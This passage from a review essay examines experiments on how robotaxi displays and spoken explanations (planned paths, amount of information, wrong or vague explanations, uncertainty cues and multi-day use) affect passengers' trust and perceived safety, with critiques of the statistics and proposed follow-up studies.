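Most other research on planned paths cannot settle this disagreement, because it tests them together with other information. *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) describes an experiment that Schneider and colleagues first published in 2021. Forty people sat in a stationary mock-up of a van and watched an almost nine-minute drive through Stuttgart on its screens. Half saw a teal line that showed the planned path and retracted when something blocked the way. They also saw markers on relevant road users, trip information in text, and LED strips that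 turned yellow or red when the car reacted to something. The other half saw only the street.

With the full package, participants felt more in control (3.70 against 2.70 out of 7), although they had no more control than the others. They rated the car as easier to understand and use (5.82 against 5.15), and their overall experience improved from negative to neutral. Perceived safety did not differ significantly (5.45 against 5.23). It was already high without the display, probably because participants were watching a film and did not feel in danger. Schneider deliberately left trust out of the thesis, so the experiment cannot support either side of the conflict.

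In interviews, however, 12 of the 20 people who saw the package complained that the car was slow to detect situations, compared with two of the 20 who did not see it, although both groups watched the same drive. The group without the display more often described the car as driving slowly and cautiously. When the displayed path changes, passengers can see when the car reacts, and they may conclude that they would have reacted sooner.

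The adjustable display that Colley and colleagues tested over three days in 2026 also included the planned path, but the path's effect on trust is as hard to isolate in that study as the effect of the colouring.

In their overview of earlier research, Colley and colleagues write that a single study found both that showing the car's planned path increased trust and that showing other road users' predicted paths increased mental load. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 study found both. The overview also omits that showing the planned path lowered trust in the 2022 study, so a designer who relied on it would not learn that the findings on trust conflict.

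### An experiment that could settle it

To resolve the conflict, researchers could film a crowded street and a quiet one with the same sensor-equipped car, and calculate its path on both with the same software. They would then make three videos of each street, showing the path as arrows, as a line, or not at all. They would explain the symbols to all participants and divide them into six groups, each watching a different video.

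If showing the path lowered trust on the crowded street and raised it on the quiet one, whether it was drawn as arrows or lines, the scene would explain the difference. If arrows lowered trust and lines raised it on both streets, the style of drawing would explain it. If both drawings raised trust on both streets, the cause might be the missing explanation in the 2022 study or the poor fit of the hand-placed arrows, and a further comparison could test these.

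An experiment with about 60 people in each of six groups, or 360 in all, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the streets as large as the whole reversal. If the street accounted for only half of the reversal, the experiment would need about four times as many people.

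## How much to tell, and which passengers want it

The experiments on predictions and planned paths changed what a display showed, but each addition also gave viewers more to take in. When their opinion of the car fell, they may have disliked that particular information or had too much of it. Designers need to know which it was to decide whether to change the message or show fewer messages.

### Amount, kind, timing and channel

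When a robotaxi stops for the woman at the crossing, it can tell passengers what it is doing ("Stopping"), why ("Pedestrian ahead") or what is around it ("Crossing ahead, van parked on the right"). These are different kinds of information. The amount of information is how many messages passengers receive and how much detail each contains. Designers also choose the timing (before, during or after the stop) and the channel, such as a screen, a chime or speech.

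Experimenters can change the timing or channel of a message without changing anything else. It is harder to change only the amount of information, because extra messages usually introduce a new kind of information too, unless they repeat earlier ones.

### Three amounts of spoken information

Colley and colleagues faced this difficulty in their 2026 study of spoken information. Their 35 participants, 23 of them sighted and 12 with impaired vision, watched three online videos of the same ride, each about six minutes long. The car had no steering wheel and drove through a city, the countryside and a short stretch of motorway. Each version kept everything from the smaller one and added to it:

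| Version | What participants heard | Spoken messages | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Safety-relevant sounds, such as a chime at the start and end | 0 | 3.10 |
| Medium | Also the car's manoeuvres and route updates | 10 | 3.97 |
| Much | Also sights on the way and the area around the parked car | 13 | 3.94 |

Trust, measured with Körber's two items, was significantly lower with little information than with the medium or largest amount. It barely changed between the medium and largest amounts. A sample of 35 people is enough to estimate that average difference to within about 0.4 points, even if each person's two ratings were unrelated. The three extra messages therefore probably had no large effect on trust, but they may have raised or lowered it slightly.

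The result for perceived safety is weaker. The three versions differed significantly overall (*p* = 0.034), but no pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The data suggest that the averages are not all equal, but do not show clearly which ones differ.

Colley and colleagues found no sign that sighted and visually impaired participants differed in trust or perceived safety, or that the amount of information affected them differently. However, the groups were so small that they could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The published trust averages also combine both groups, which could hide a smaller gain among sighted participants. For example, if the visually impaired participants had gained 1.5 points in trust from the medium version, the sighted participants would have gained only about 0.5.

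### Too much information, or the wrong kind?

Colley and colleagues interpret the levelling off as information saturation, the point beyond which more information brings no further benefit. A simpler explanation may be that passengers could learn nothing about how well the car drives from the sights and surroundings described only in the largest version, so they had little reason to trust the car more. Three more messages about pedestrians or braking might have had a different effect.

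Participants' ratings support this reading. Sighted participants rated information about crossing pedestrians 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and information about unforeseen events 4.4, compared with 3.9 for sights and 3.7 for surroundings. Visually impaired participants also rated sights and surroundings lowest.

The step from little to medium information is just as hard to interpret, because it added manoeuvres and route updates at the same time and replaced near silence with speech. The dashboard was the same in every version, with icons, short texts and a map of nearby pedestrians and vehicles, so sighted participants could see some of the spoken information even in the smallest version. Their trust may have risen because the car now told them aloud what they would otherwise have had to look for on the screen.

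Colley and colleagues chose nested versions so that each would clearly contain more information than the last. Combining the five categories in every possible way would have produced 32 versions, too many for one session. That design would have separated the amount of information from the kind, because each category would have appeared both with and without the others, although Colley and colleagues also argue that it would have mixed the two up.

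Four versions of a ride would be enough to test for saturation. The car could give five or ten messages, about either its driving or the sights. If passengers reach saturation, ten messages should raise trust no more than five on either subject. If only the subject matters, messages about driving should raise trust more than messages about the sights, whether there are five or ten.

Colley and colleagues write that additional information requires more mental effort, but they report no significant effect of the amount of information on mental workload. Self-rated awareness also did not differ significantly between the medium and largest amounts.

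### What the car is doing and why

Research with drivers has separated kinds of information more clearly. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) used a driving simulator in which the car could brake automatically. Before it braked, a voice announced what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead") or both.

Drivers preferred hearing only the reason for the car's action, and drove better with it than with a description of the action alone. They drove most safely when they heard both, but this also increased their negative feelings. Safer driving may be worth some annoyance to a driver, but a robotaxi passenger isn't driving, so the reason alone looks like the better choice. Passengers also learn something new from the reason, since they can already feel the car braking.

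The combined message was also longer, so the negative feelings could have come from its length or from hearing about the action as well as the reason. Testing a long message that gave only the reason would help separate these explanations.

In *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, participants watched two videos of each of three driving scenes, with explanations from a driver assistance system that varied in detail. More detail generally gave them a better experience and more confidence in the system. *Balancing transparency and control* (Peintner, Manger and colleagues, 2025) examined how the detail of explanations affects people's perception of automated vehicles. *Human-centric explanations for users in automated vehicles*, a systematic review from the same year, covers explanations more broadly.

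### When the situation feels dangerous

An explanation that reassures passengers on a quiet road may alarm them in a dangerous situation. *Information vs situation* (2025), a paper from Uppsala University, summarises an experiment by Ha and colleagues (2020) that used four automated driving situations with different levels of risk. The experiment compared no explanation, a simple one and an "attributional" one, which traces the car's behaviour to a cause. When people perceived little risk, trust was highest with the attributional explanation and lowest with none. When they perceived high risk, the order reversed.

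The Uppsala researchers' own experiment suggests the opposite. They asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine themselves at the wheel and showed them still images of two trips. In one, on a motorway, the car braked hard when another vehicle cut in dangerously. In the other, on a suburban street, the car slowed down for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. Half the participants saw only navigation and speed, while the others also saw the data the car was processing and the action it recommended.

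The two groups trusted the car about equally while nothing unusual was happening. When the other vehicle cut in or the car slowed unexpectedly, people with the fuller display trusted the car significantly more. The largest difference was in comfort on the suburban street. If we randomly paired people from the two groups, the person with the fuller display would have felt more comfortable in about 64 percent of pairs, counting ties as half.

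The two experiments may disagree because an explanation that only names a danger may confirm a passenger's fear, while the fuller Uppsala display also recommended a response. If so, a robotaxi in a risky situation should announce "Braking for the merging car" and not just "Car merging". In Koo's study, though, messages that gave both the action and the reason for it increased drivers' negative feelings, so researchers would need to test this with passengers in both calm and risky situations.

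In DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan said that explanations promote trust only if the car gives them before it acts, and that those given afterwards "don't seem to do much". A message that appears after the car has stopped may therefore clear up a passenger's confusion without raising trust. Passengers also need enough notice to use the information. In the study of spoken information, one visually impaired participant found two seconds' notice too short and asked for earlier signals.

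### More information only in complicated traffic

If passengers mainly need information at difficult moments, a display could show little for the rest of the ride. Hartwich and colleagues (2021) tested this with 50 people aged 20 to 38 who had never used a highly automated vehicle. Each sat in the passenger seat of a stationary simulator for three identical automated rides of seven kilometres, through a city and then along a country road.

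On one ride, the centre screen showed only the speed. On another, it always showed the traffic the car had detected, traffic lights and signs, and a countdown to the next manoeuvre. The context-adaptive version normally showed a few basics, such as the speed limit and remaining distance. It added the full information ten seconds before each of nine complicated situations, such as a junction or an obstacle, and removed it afterwards. Passengers saw the full information for only 26 percent of the ride.

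Both displays significantly increased trust compared with the speedometer alone, and trust did not differ significantly between them. Participants also used a hand-held lever to report discomfort during the ride. They reported almost none in simple traffic, but discomfort peaked at junctions and when the car had to deal with other road users. Both displays reduced these peaks. Passengers were already comfortable for most of the ride, so showing information permanently could do little more to reduce discomfort.

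Hartwich and colleagues also asked whether distrustful passengers need more information. They split participants into a lower-trust group of 24 and a higher-trust group of 26, using the middle of the range of trust reported before the experiment as the cutoff.

| | Lower initial trust | Higher initial trust |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety and comfort tended to be highest with | Permanent information | Context-adaptive information |
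| Best understanding of the car's driving with | Permanent information | Similar with both displays |
| Trust after the ride | Higher with either display than without | Higher with either display than without |
| Preferred display | Context-adaptive, by a smaller margin | Context-adaptive, by a larger margin |

Matching the display to the passenger would make sense if these groups responded differently to the two displays, but the statistical evidence that they did is only modest. The effect of the displays differed significantly between the groups for perceived safety, understanding and comfort, but not for enjoyment, lever-rated discomfort or any of the three measures of trust. Three significant results out of eight are more than chance would usually produce. However, the smallest *p* value was 0.010, which would not be significant after a strict correction for eight tests.

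More importantly, those tests covered all three rides, including the one with only a speedometer. The groups differed most on that ride, and both displays helped the lower-trust group more. This pattern alone could produce a significant result, even if distrustful people did not need permanent information. The lower-trust group also had more room to improve because it started lower on the scale.

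Another problem with the perceived safety result is that participants rated whether they had been sure the vehicle could handle traffic safely, which is closer to trust than to feeling calm. Körber's scale, which measures trust more directly, showed no such difference between the groups.

The experiment therefore gives stronger support for showing information when traffic is complicated than for giving trusting and distrustful people different displays. Research on driverless shuttles also favours showing information selectively. According to *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), targeted information improves passengers' understanding and experience.

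### Letting software adjust the display

Sorting passengers into two groups is a crude way to personalise a display. People who want an overlay may disagree about how large or transparent it should be, and they may not know which settings suit them until they try several.

*OptiCarVis* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian optimisation to search for each person's best display. Each person saw a design during a short simulated ride and rated it on trust, perceived safety, mental workload and other qualities. The software used the ratings so far to estimate how that person would rate designs they had not yet seen. It then chose the next design, either to refine a promising one or to explore settings with little data.

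The software adjusted the same 16 display settings as in the three-day study from 2026. A change may improve trust but increase workload, so there may be no single best design. The software searched for the Pareto front, the set of designs that could not improve on one measure without getting worse on another.

The online experiment divided 117 people into six groups. One group saw no display, another saw a standard design averaged from eight specialists' settings, and a third made their own designs. In the other three groups, the software started its search from random settings in one, the standard design in another and the participant's own design in the last.

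| Display | Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | Mental workload (1 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average design | −0.25 | 9.76 |
| Participant's own design | −0.70 | 9.03 |
| Optimised from random settings | 1.32 | 6.71 |
| Optimised from specialists' design | 0.95 | 6.12 |
| Optimised from participant's own design | 0.74 | 6.72 |

Trust was significantly higher with designs optimised from random settings (an average of 3.94 out of 5) than with the specialists' design (3.04). Compared with no display, however, the optimised designs significantly improved only how predictable and understandable the car seemed (from 3.08 to 4.03), not trust or perceived safety. The experiment is therefore better evidence that trust can depend on how well a display suits passengers than that passengers need a display at all.

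Even the advantage over the other displays may come partly from the optimisation groups having more time to get used to the car. They could take 10 or 15 short rides before a final three-minute one, while people with the specialists' design or their own took only the three-minute ride. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra rides probably made the scenario more familiar.

The analysis may have widened the gap further. For the optimisation groups, Jansen and colleagues compared the ratings on each person's Pareto front, which leaves out any design that scored worse than another on at least one measure and better on none. People's ratings vary a little even when nothing changes, so keeping the better ones raises the average. The groups that rated only one ride had no lower ratings to leave out. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same number of rides and use only their ratings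 of a new final ride.

The software switched many elements off for most people, whereas participants who designed their own displays tended to keep the elements on and make them fairly opaque. Jansen and colleagues suggest that these participants were curious to see everything. After the experiment, one participant reported feeling more at ease with little information on the display.

### A better fit or just a change?

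If a personalised display works because it fits the passenger, the benefit should remain after the novelty has worn off. Colley and colleagues tested this in their three-day follow-up with 74 people. After the first day, they randomly divided the participants who had a display into two groups. The software kept adjusting the display after each day's ratings for one group and left it unchanged for the other.

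Over the three days, participants came to find the unchanging displays less attractive and less useful, while ratings of the adjusted displays rose. Perceived safety barely changed among participants with the unchanging displays and increased among those with the adjusted ones. Getting used to the car cannot explain that difference, because both groups took the same rides on the second and third days.

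Averaged over all three days, trust was clearly higher in the group with continued adjustment, but that average includes the first day, before the groups were treated differently. A better test is whether trust developed differently from then on, and that difference was not significant (*p* ≈ 0.08). The equivalent test for perceived safety was significant, though only just (*p* = 0.044).

Continued adjustment also gave people something new to look at each day, so a display that changed at random might have held their interest too. And people may rate a display more highly if they feel they helped create it. When asked how much the design felt like their own, participants with continued adjustment averaged 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others, although only about 15 people gave complete answers.

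The differences between people's final designs also don't prove that the software found their individual tastes, because it would choose different settings for different people even if their ratings varied at random. Researchers could check this by running the whole search twice for each person. If the software did find individual tastes, a person's two final designs should resemble each other more than they resemble other people's.

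A further experiment could separate the effect of fit from that of novelty by pairing participants. Both would rate the displays daily, but the displays would be adjusted only to the first participant's ratings, and the second would see the same sequence. Both would therefore see changes equally often and could believe that their ratings mattered. If perceived safety rose equally in both, fit would not explain the rise.

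### Who should decide?

A passenger could also choose how much to see or hear, and preferences differ enough to make this worthwhile. In a small workshop before the Uppsala experiment, some participants wanted the car to communicate explicitly only in an emergency. Others wanted to check at any moment how it understood the scene, and considered this crucial to trusting it. In the study of spoken information, one visually impaired participant wanted to switch off the sightseeing messages, while a blind participant wanted many more details, including the car's speed and how much of the trip was complete.

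However, choosing an amount of information is easier than designing a display. In the OptiCarVis experiment, the people who set all 16 options themselves gave the lowest ratings for perceived safety, perhaps because they had to choose before they had experienced a full ride. A few presets, such as "only when something unusual happens" and "always", would be easier to choose from. *Explainability in Automated Driving* goes further, proposing a language model that words explanations to suit the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation. Such a system would still need an off switch, because passengers may want to sleep, whatever their expertise.

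## Errors, uncertainty and whether the trust is deserved

A passenger can have the display she wants and feel at ease with it even if the car performs badly. People who argue for showing passengers more of the surroundings conclude that passengers' trust will then match what the vehicle can do.

### When trust matches the car

*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) follows Muir's 1987 definition of calibrated trust as trust that exactly reflects a system's capabilities and actual performance. Overtrust exceeds what the car can do, and may lead a passenger to board a car that often fails to detect cyclists. With undertrust, which falls short of the car's abilities, a passenger may refuse a car that drives more safely than she does.

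A higher average trust score can accompany better or worse calibration. For example, suppose a good car handles 90 of every 100 difficult situations and a poor one handles 50. Each passenger rides in one of the cars, then estimates how many of the next 100 difficult situations it will handle.

| | Estimate for the good car (true value 90) | Estimate for the poor car (true value 50) | Average estimate | Average error |
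|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Display A | 85 | 55 | 70 | 5 |
| Display B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 20 |

Both displays raise average trust from 60 to 70. Display A halves the average error because passengers can tell the cars apart more easily, while Display B doubles it because the poor car now looks as capable as the good one. A researcher who tested either display in only one car, or who looked only at average trust, could not tell whether the display had reduced or increased the average error.

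Scores from ordinary trust questionnaires are also hard to compare with a car's reliability, because the two are measured in different units. Nobody can say whether 3.9 out of 5 on "I trust the system" is too high for a car that handles 90 percent of difficult situations. Researchers can only check whether people trust the more reliable car more, and whether a display makes that difference clearer.

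### What a real test needs

A test of calibration therefore needs at least two cars whose reliability is known and differs, each tested with and without the display. Almost all the display experiments described so far used a single car that drove the same way in every version, so they cannot test calibration.

In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) varied the car's reliability but not the display. Their 42 participants, all students with driving licences, watched videos in the role of level 3 drivers. In each of three sessions, they saw a car face 20 situations and fail in one, four or six of them, which made it 95, 80 or 70 percent accurate. Nobody told them these figures, but their average trust was higher when the car was more accurate.

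That does not necessarily show good calibration, because participants rated their trust after seeing how each video ended. They gave much lower ratings to videos in which the car failed, so a set with six failures would have a lower average rating even if participants had learned nothing about the car in general. They also had to decide before each outcome whether they wanted to take over. Measures based on these decisions depended on whether participants had first watched ten successes or ten failures, but did not differ significantly with the car's accuracy.

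*Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) came closer to a robotaxi passenger's situation. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated level 4 car with an emergency stop button. They earned points for time spent in automated mode and lost 10,000 for a crash. Each ride contained five hazards. One group of 21 rode in a car that could handle only one of them, and another group of 12 in a car that could handle four. Before the second ride, a researcher told participants about the car's limits, for example that its cheap camera worked poorly in fog.

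| | Car that handles 1 of 5 hazards | Car that handles 4 of 5 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the explanation (0 to 100) | 32.4 | 54.2 |
| Trust after the explanation | 65.4 | 70.5 |
| Needless stops per ride, before | 0.47 | 2.41 |
| Needless stops per ride, after | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Trust rose in both groups, but the difference between the cars shrank from about 22 points to 5. If the ratings measure belief in the car's ability, calibration got worse, because people trusted a car that failed at four hazards out of five almost as much as one that failed at one. However, Khastgir and colleagues defined trust to participants as confidence that the system "does what it says on the box". A weak car can meet that definition once someone has explained its weaknesses, because it then performs as described.

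Participants' behaviour suggests they understood the warning. Those in the weaker car stopped it more often, sometimes needlessly, and crashed less. All 21 crashed on their first ride, and eight crashed on their second. Avoiding a crash could also have raised their trust ratings, whatever they thought of the car's ability.

Explanations can produce overtrust too. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested 30 drivers using level 3 automation with a talking assistant whose information was accurate either 100 or 67 percent of the time. Drivers' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Drivers obeyed the unreliable assistant's takeover requests less often than the reliable one's when the assistant explained itself only if asked, but about as often when it gave explanations unprompted. Taylor and colleagues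 conclude that the unprompted explanations hid the difference in reliability. But drivers always experienced the version with unprompted explanations first, and those who obeyed a takeover request may have been cautious rather than trusting.

### Reassuring passengers or informing them

A display can aim to make passengers feel at ease or to tell them how well the car is coping. If the car drives well and the display is accurate, the same information does both. The aims conflict when the information is bad news, because showing it helps passengers judge the car but also worries them.

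The case for reassurance is strongest when the car is very safe and the passenger can do nothing about its errors. If a robotaxi injures far fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's crash figures suggest, a frightened passenger who goes back to driving puts herself at greater risk. Many recognition errors also have no effect on the ride. If the software mistakes a van for a bus but still stops behind it properly, a developer can use the error to improve the software, but showing it to the passenger only gives her a reason to worry.

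Informing passengers matters most when cars differ in quality and passengers can choose between them. If every company leaves errors out of its display, a company with poor software looks as competent as one with good software. Passengers then cannot avoid the worse service, and its operator has less reason to improve it. Companies also have a commercial interest in deciding that an error is harmless. And some passengers can act on what they learn, as those with a stop button did in the simulator.

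Showing passengers only the errors that matter is difficult because the software usually does not detect its own errors. If it misclassifies a van as a bus, it will report a bus. Designers can, however, choose how much detail to give. A less specific message can remain correct despite such an error, because the word "vehicle" describes both a van and a bus.

### Vague words and visible mistakes

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested this choice with 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Each person took three rides of about four to five minutes in a level 4 car that announced what was around it and explained its actions. Participants could not take control, and the car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

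On one ride the explanations were vague. Pedestrians were called "road users", everything from bicycles to cars was a "vehicle", and a traffic light was a "traffic sign", with no mention of its colour. The explanations on the other two rides were specific. On one of these rides, only 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong. For example, the car might announce a cyclist when a pedestrian was crossing, or move off at a green light while explaining that the light was switched off.

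| | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses for unease or confusion | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride where the explanations revealed many errors than on either of the other rides. It was 1.14 points higher than on the ride with few errors, or about 0.8 standard deviations. On that ride with many errors, participants also pressed a button more often to report feeling anxious, unsafe or confused. In their comments, 25 of the 39 described its explanations as implausible.

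Omeiza and colleagues also claim in the abstract that vague explanations "led to lower feelings of safety", but their results do not support this. Perceived safety was only 0.04 points lower with vague explanations than with specific ones that contained few errors, and the difference was not significant. It was about a point higher with vague explanations than with specific ones that contained many errors, though they report that this difference was not significant either. In their introduction, they correctly describe the effect of specificity on perceived safety as non-significant.

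The difference between few and many revealed errors does hold up. Calculated from the published mean ranks, the corrected *p* value for perceived safety is about 0.03 between those two rides and about 0.065 between vague explanations and many errors. The same calculation reproduces the published values for anxiety, but the published value of 0.017 for the wish to take over appears to be uncorrected, and the correction would raise it to about 0.05. The evidence that revealed errors make passengers want to take over is therefore weaker than the evidence that they make passengers anxious.

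Vague explanations reassured participants about as well as nearly faultless specific ones. One participant felt that general words such as "vehicle" showed a better understanding of the surroundings because they were correct. But six participants found the vague explanations unintelligible, and one wanted to hear whether the light was red or green.

Every ride in the experiment included explanations, so the results cannot show whether vague messages reassured anyone or merely did no harm. Each version also used a different route through the same virtual town, which may have affected the ratings. It is also unclear whether anxiety rises sharply after the second or third error, or only when errors are as common as on the worst ride, where half of the explanations were wrong.

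### Good driving with a bad explanation

In Omeiza and colleagues' experiment, passengers might have been reacting to the route or the traffic. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) removed that possibility by changing only the explanation, given in speech and text, while the driving stayed the same. Each of the 232 participants watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, seeing nine situations three times in random order with a different explanation each time.

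When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version announced that it was braking for a pedestrian. Another version gave the right action but the wrong reason, announcing that the car was braking for a cyclist. The worst version got both wrong, announcing that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

| | All correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
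| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

When the explanations were wrong, people rated both the explanations and the driving lower, although the driving had not changed. After adjustment for differences between people and situations, confidence in the driving was 1.46 points lower when the explanation gave a wrong reason and 2.29 points lower when it gave both a wrong action and a wrong reason. These differences are roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations of individual ratings, conventionally a medium and a large effect.

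The potential consequences of an error also mattered. The researchers separated wrongly announced actions that would have caused a crash if carried out, such as a left turn into oncoming traffic, from harmless wrong turns. Potentially harmful errors lowered confidence in the driving by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by 0.46. Comfort fell by 0.38, which was not significant (*p* = 0.07), although Kaufman and colleagues count it among the effects in their discussion.

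Some features of the experiment probably made these effects larger than they would be in a robotaxi. Two thirds of the explanations each person received were wrong, and seeing the same drive again with a different explanation drew attention to the mistakes. The participants were also young, averaging 23.6 years old. Their general trust in automated vehicles did not change significantly over the experiment, so they seem to have blamed the car in the video rather than the technology as a whole.

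Kaufman and colleagues advise companies to provide accurate explanations or possibly none at all. Their experiment supports accuracy, but it had no condition without explanations, so it cannot rule out that a partly wrong explanation is better than none for some passengers.

### Are passengers right to blame the driving?

Whether a wrong explanation is evidence of bad driving depends on how the car produces it. If the explanation draws on the same detections as the driving software, a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may also be planning for a cyclist. Cyclists move faster and turn differently, so the same mistake could lead to a bad decision next time. If separate software writes the explanation afterwards, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving.

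Passengers do not know which kind of software their car has, so it is reasonable for them to lose some confidence, as it is when a display fails to mark a cyclist.

One faultless 20-second drive does not show whether passengers' trust is deserved either, because it reveals very little about how the car would handle the next thousand pedestrians.

People lost more confidence when the car announced the wrong action as well as misidentifying an object, which is harder to defend. When a car announces that it is merging right and then brakes correctly, its driving software evidently did not act on the announcement, so the fault probably lies in the software that generates the explanations. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist could more easily come from perception that the driving also uses. People may have feared that the car had nearly merged, or may simply have reacted to the more obvious mistake.

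People do not always mix up a car's systems in this way. *Team at Your Service* reports an experiment in which level 2 drivers, who had to supervise the car, talked to separate assistants for its different systems. The drivers distinguished well between the systems and based their trust mainly on the driving automation. An assistant that explains the driving is harder to separate from the driving automation than one with another job.

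Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation and the driving, so that passengers can see that the car still drives properly when its explanation fails. They also warn that a reassuring indicator would encourage overtrust if the explanation and the driving depend on the same faulty detection.

### Showing how sure the car is

A car could show that it is unsure instead of announcing a cyclist and being wrong. Most research on uncertainty displays concerns drivers who may have to take over. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), for example, tests three designs intended to draw level 3 users' eyes back to the road while they do something else.

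Studies disagree on whether showing drivers the automation's uncertainty increases their trust. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers who saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain kept a larger safety margin when it failed, and trusted it more. Helldin and colleagues (2013) found that drivers who could see the car's confidence level while it drove in snow took over faster but trusted it less. Either change could be an improvement, depending on whether the drivers had trusted the car too little or too much beforehand.

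Kunze et al. (2019), in *Automation transparency*, found that showing uncertainty helped drivers calibrate their trust and take over more safely, but the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with other tasks. Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), responded with a display that people can notice in their peripheral vision. According to Omeiza and colleagues, this approach reduced workload and improved takeovers.

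Robotaxi passengers cannot take over, so a display that shows them the software's uncertainty can only worry them unless it also shows how the car is responding, such as by slowing down until it is clear whether a pedestrian will cross. The flickering overlay in the Ulm study showed the uncertainty without a response, and average trust did not change.

An uncertainty display also has to be accurate. If it shows 70 percent confidence on 100 occasions, the software should be right on about 70 of them. If the software is right on only 40, passengers who believe the figure will overtrust the car because the display seems to show the car's limits.

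### Information passengers can check

In *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) tested how much being able to check a display against the road matters. They seated 28 licensed drivers in a simulated level 4 car that could see through fog, while the drivers could see only 50 metres. The car overtook a slower vehicle four times on a country road. Participants did not have to drive, but the researchers asked them to abort the manoeuvre by pressing the brake if they felt uncomfortable or unsafe.

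Half the participants had a display showing a bird's-eye view of the road and the vehicles the car had detected. Half of those with the display and half of those without it encountered oncoming traffic. Participants who had both the display and oncoming traffic could watch a vehicle approach on the display and then see it emerge from the fog at the expected moment. They rejected 18 percent of the overtaking manoeuvres, compared with 68 percent in the other three groups.

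When there was no oncoming traffic, the display did not reduce rejections, and trust was lower with the display than without it. An empty lane on the screen could mean that the road was clear or that the car could not detect oncoming vehicles, and participants could not tell which. They could check that the display correctly showed the slower vehicle ahead, but this apparently did not convince them that the car would also detect an oncoming one.

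The evidence is fragile because each group had only seven people and the combined effect of the display and the traffic was only just significant for both rejections and trust (*p* = 0.040 in each case). The car and its display made no mistakes in any group. The experiment therefore shows that people trust a reliable car more when they can check its information, but it didn't test whether they would notice mistakes. Testing that would require giving some participants a display that missed oncoming vehicles.

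Woide and colleagues recommend showing the bird's-eye view throughout the ride, so that passengers can check it before a critical moment. Hartwich's context-adaptive display conflicts with this advice because it added detail only shortly before difficult situations, leaving passengers little time to check whether the detail was right. A designer could keep a simple map of detected vehicles on screen throughout the ride and save the other details for junctions and obstacles.

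## What changes over repeated rides

A passenger who takes a robotaxi to work every day has many chances to check its display against the road. Her trust may rise because the display is repeatedly correct or because she keeps arriving safely. The third step of the argument for showing passengers more information about the surroundings is that the resulting gain in trust and perceived safety lasts over repeated rides.

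### Why one session is not enough

A single session can make a display seem better or worse than it would be in daily use. A colourful overlay may impress a passenger on her first ride but annoy her by the tenth. Passengers may also need several rides before an unfamiliar overlay becomes useful to them.

A passenger's trust and safety ratings can change for several reasons. She learns the display, so she no longer has to work out what a yellow sign above someone's head means. She gets used to the ride and stops tensing up when the car brakes later than she would. She sees more errors, which may lower her trust, or she may learn to ignore them if nothing bad follows. Repeating the questionnaire can also affect her answers. She may remember ticking 4 yesterday and tick it again, or guess that the researchers expect her trust to grow and answer accordingly.

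Passengers would get used to the ride and the questionnaire even without a display, so a rise in their average ratings doesn't show whether the display caused it.

The label "long-term" is a poor guide to how many sessions a study included. According to Jansen and colleagues, a 2025 review of 96 studies of drivers and vehicles found that researchers use it for as few as two.

### Three days of commuting by video

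Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people in the United States six eight-minute videos over three days, one each morning and one each evening. The car followed a 2.5-kilometre route through busy streets in Ulm, towards work in the morning and back home in the evening. It drove smoothly and never had an accident.

Neural networks produced the overlay, so it contained their actual mistakes. The network that coloured vehicles, people and signs scored 86.1 percent on a standard set of street images for how closely its coloured areas matched the true ones. The network that predicted whether pedestrians would cross had an average precision of 83.1 percent. Neither figure measures how often the overlay was wrong in these videos.

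The researchers explained the symbols before the first ride. After every ride, participants rated their trust on Körber's two items, their perceived safety on the four word pairs and their awareness on the SART. They also rated how predictable and understandable the car was.

| | Day 1 | Day 3 | Change | Share of the scale | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.92 | +0.49 | 12% | 0.50 |
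| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.94 | 1.60 | +0.66 | 11% | 0.39 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.05 | +0.22 | 6% | 0.30 |

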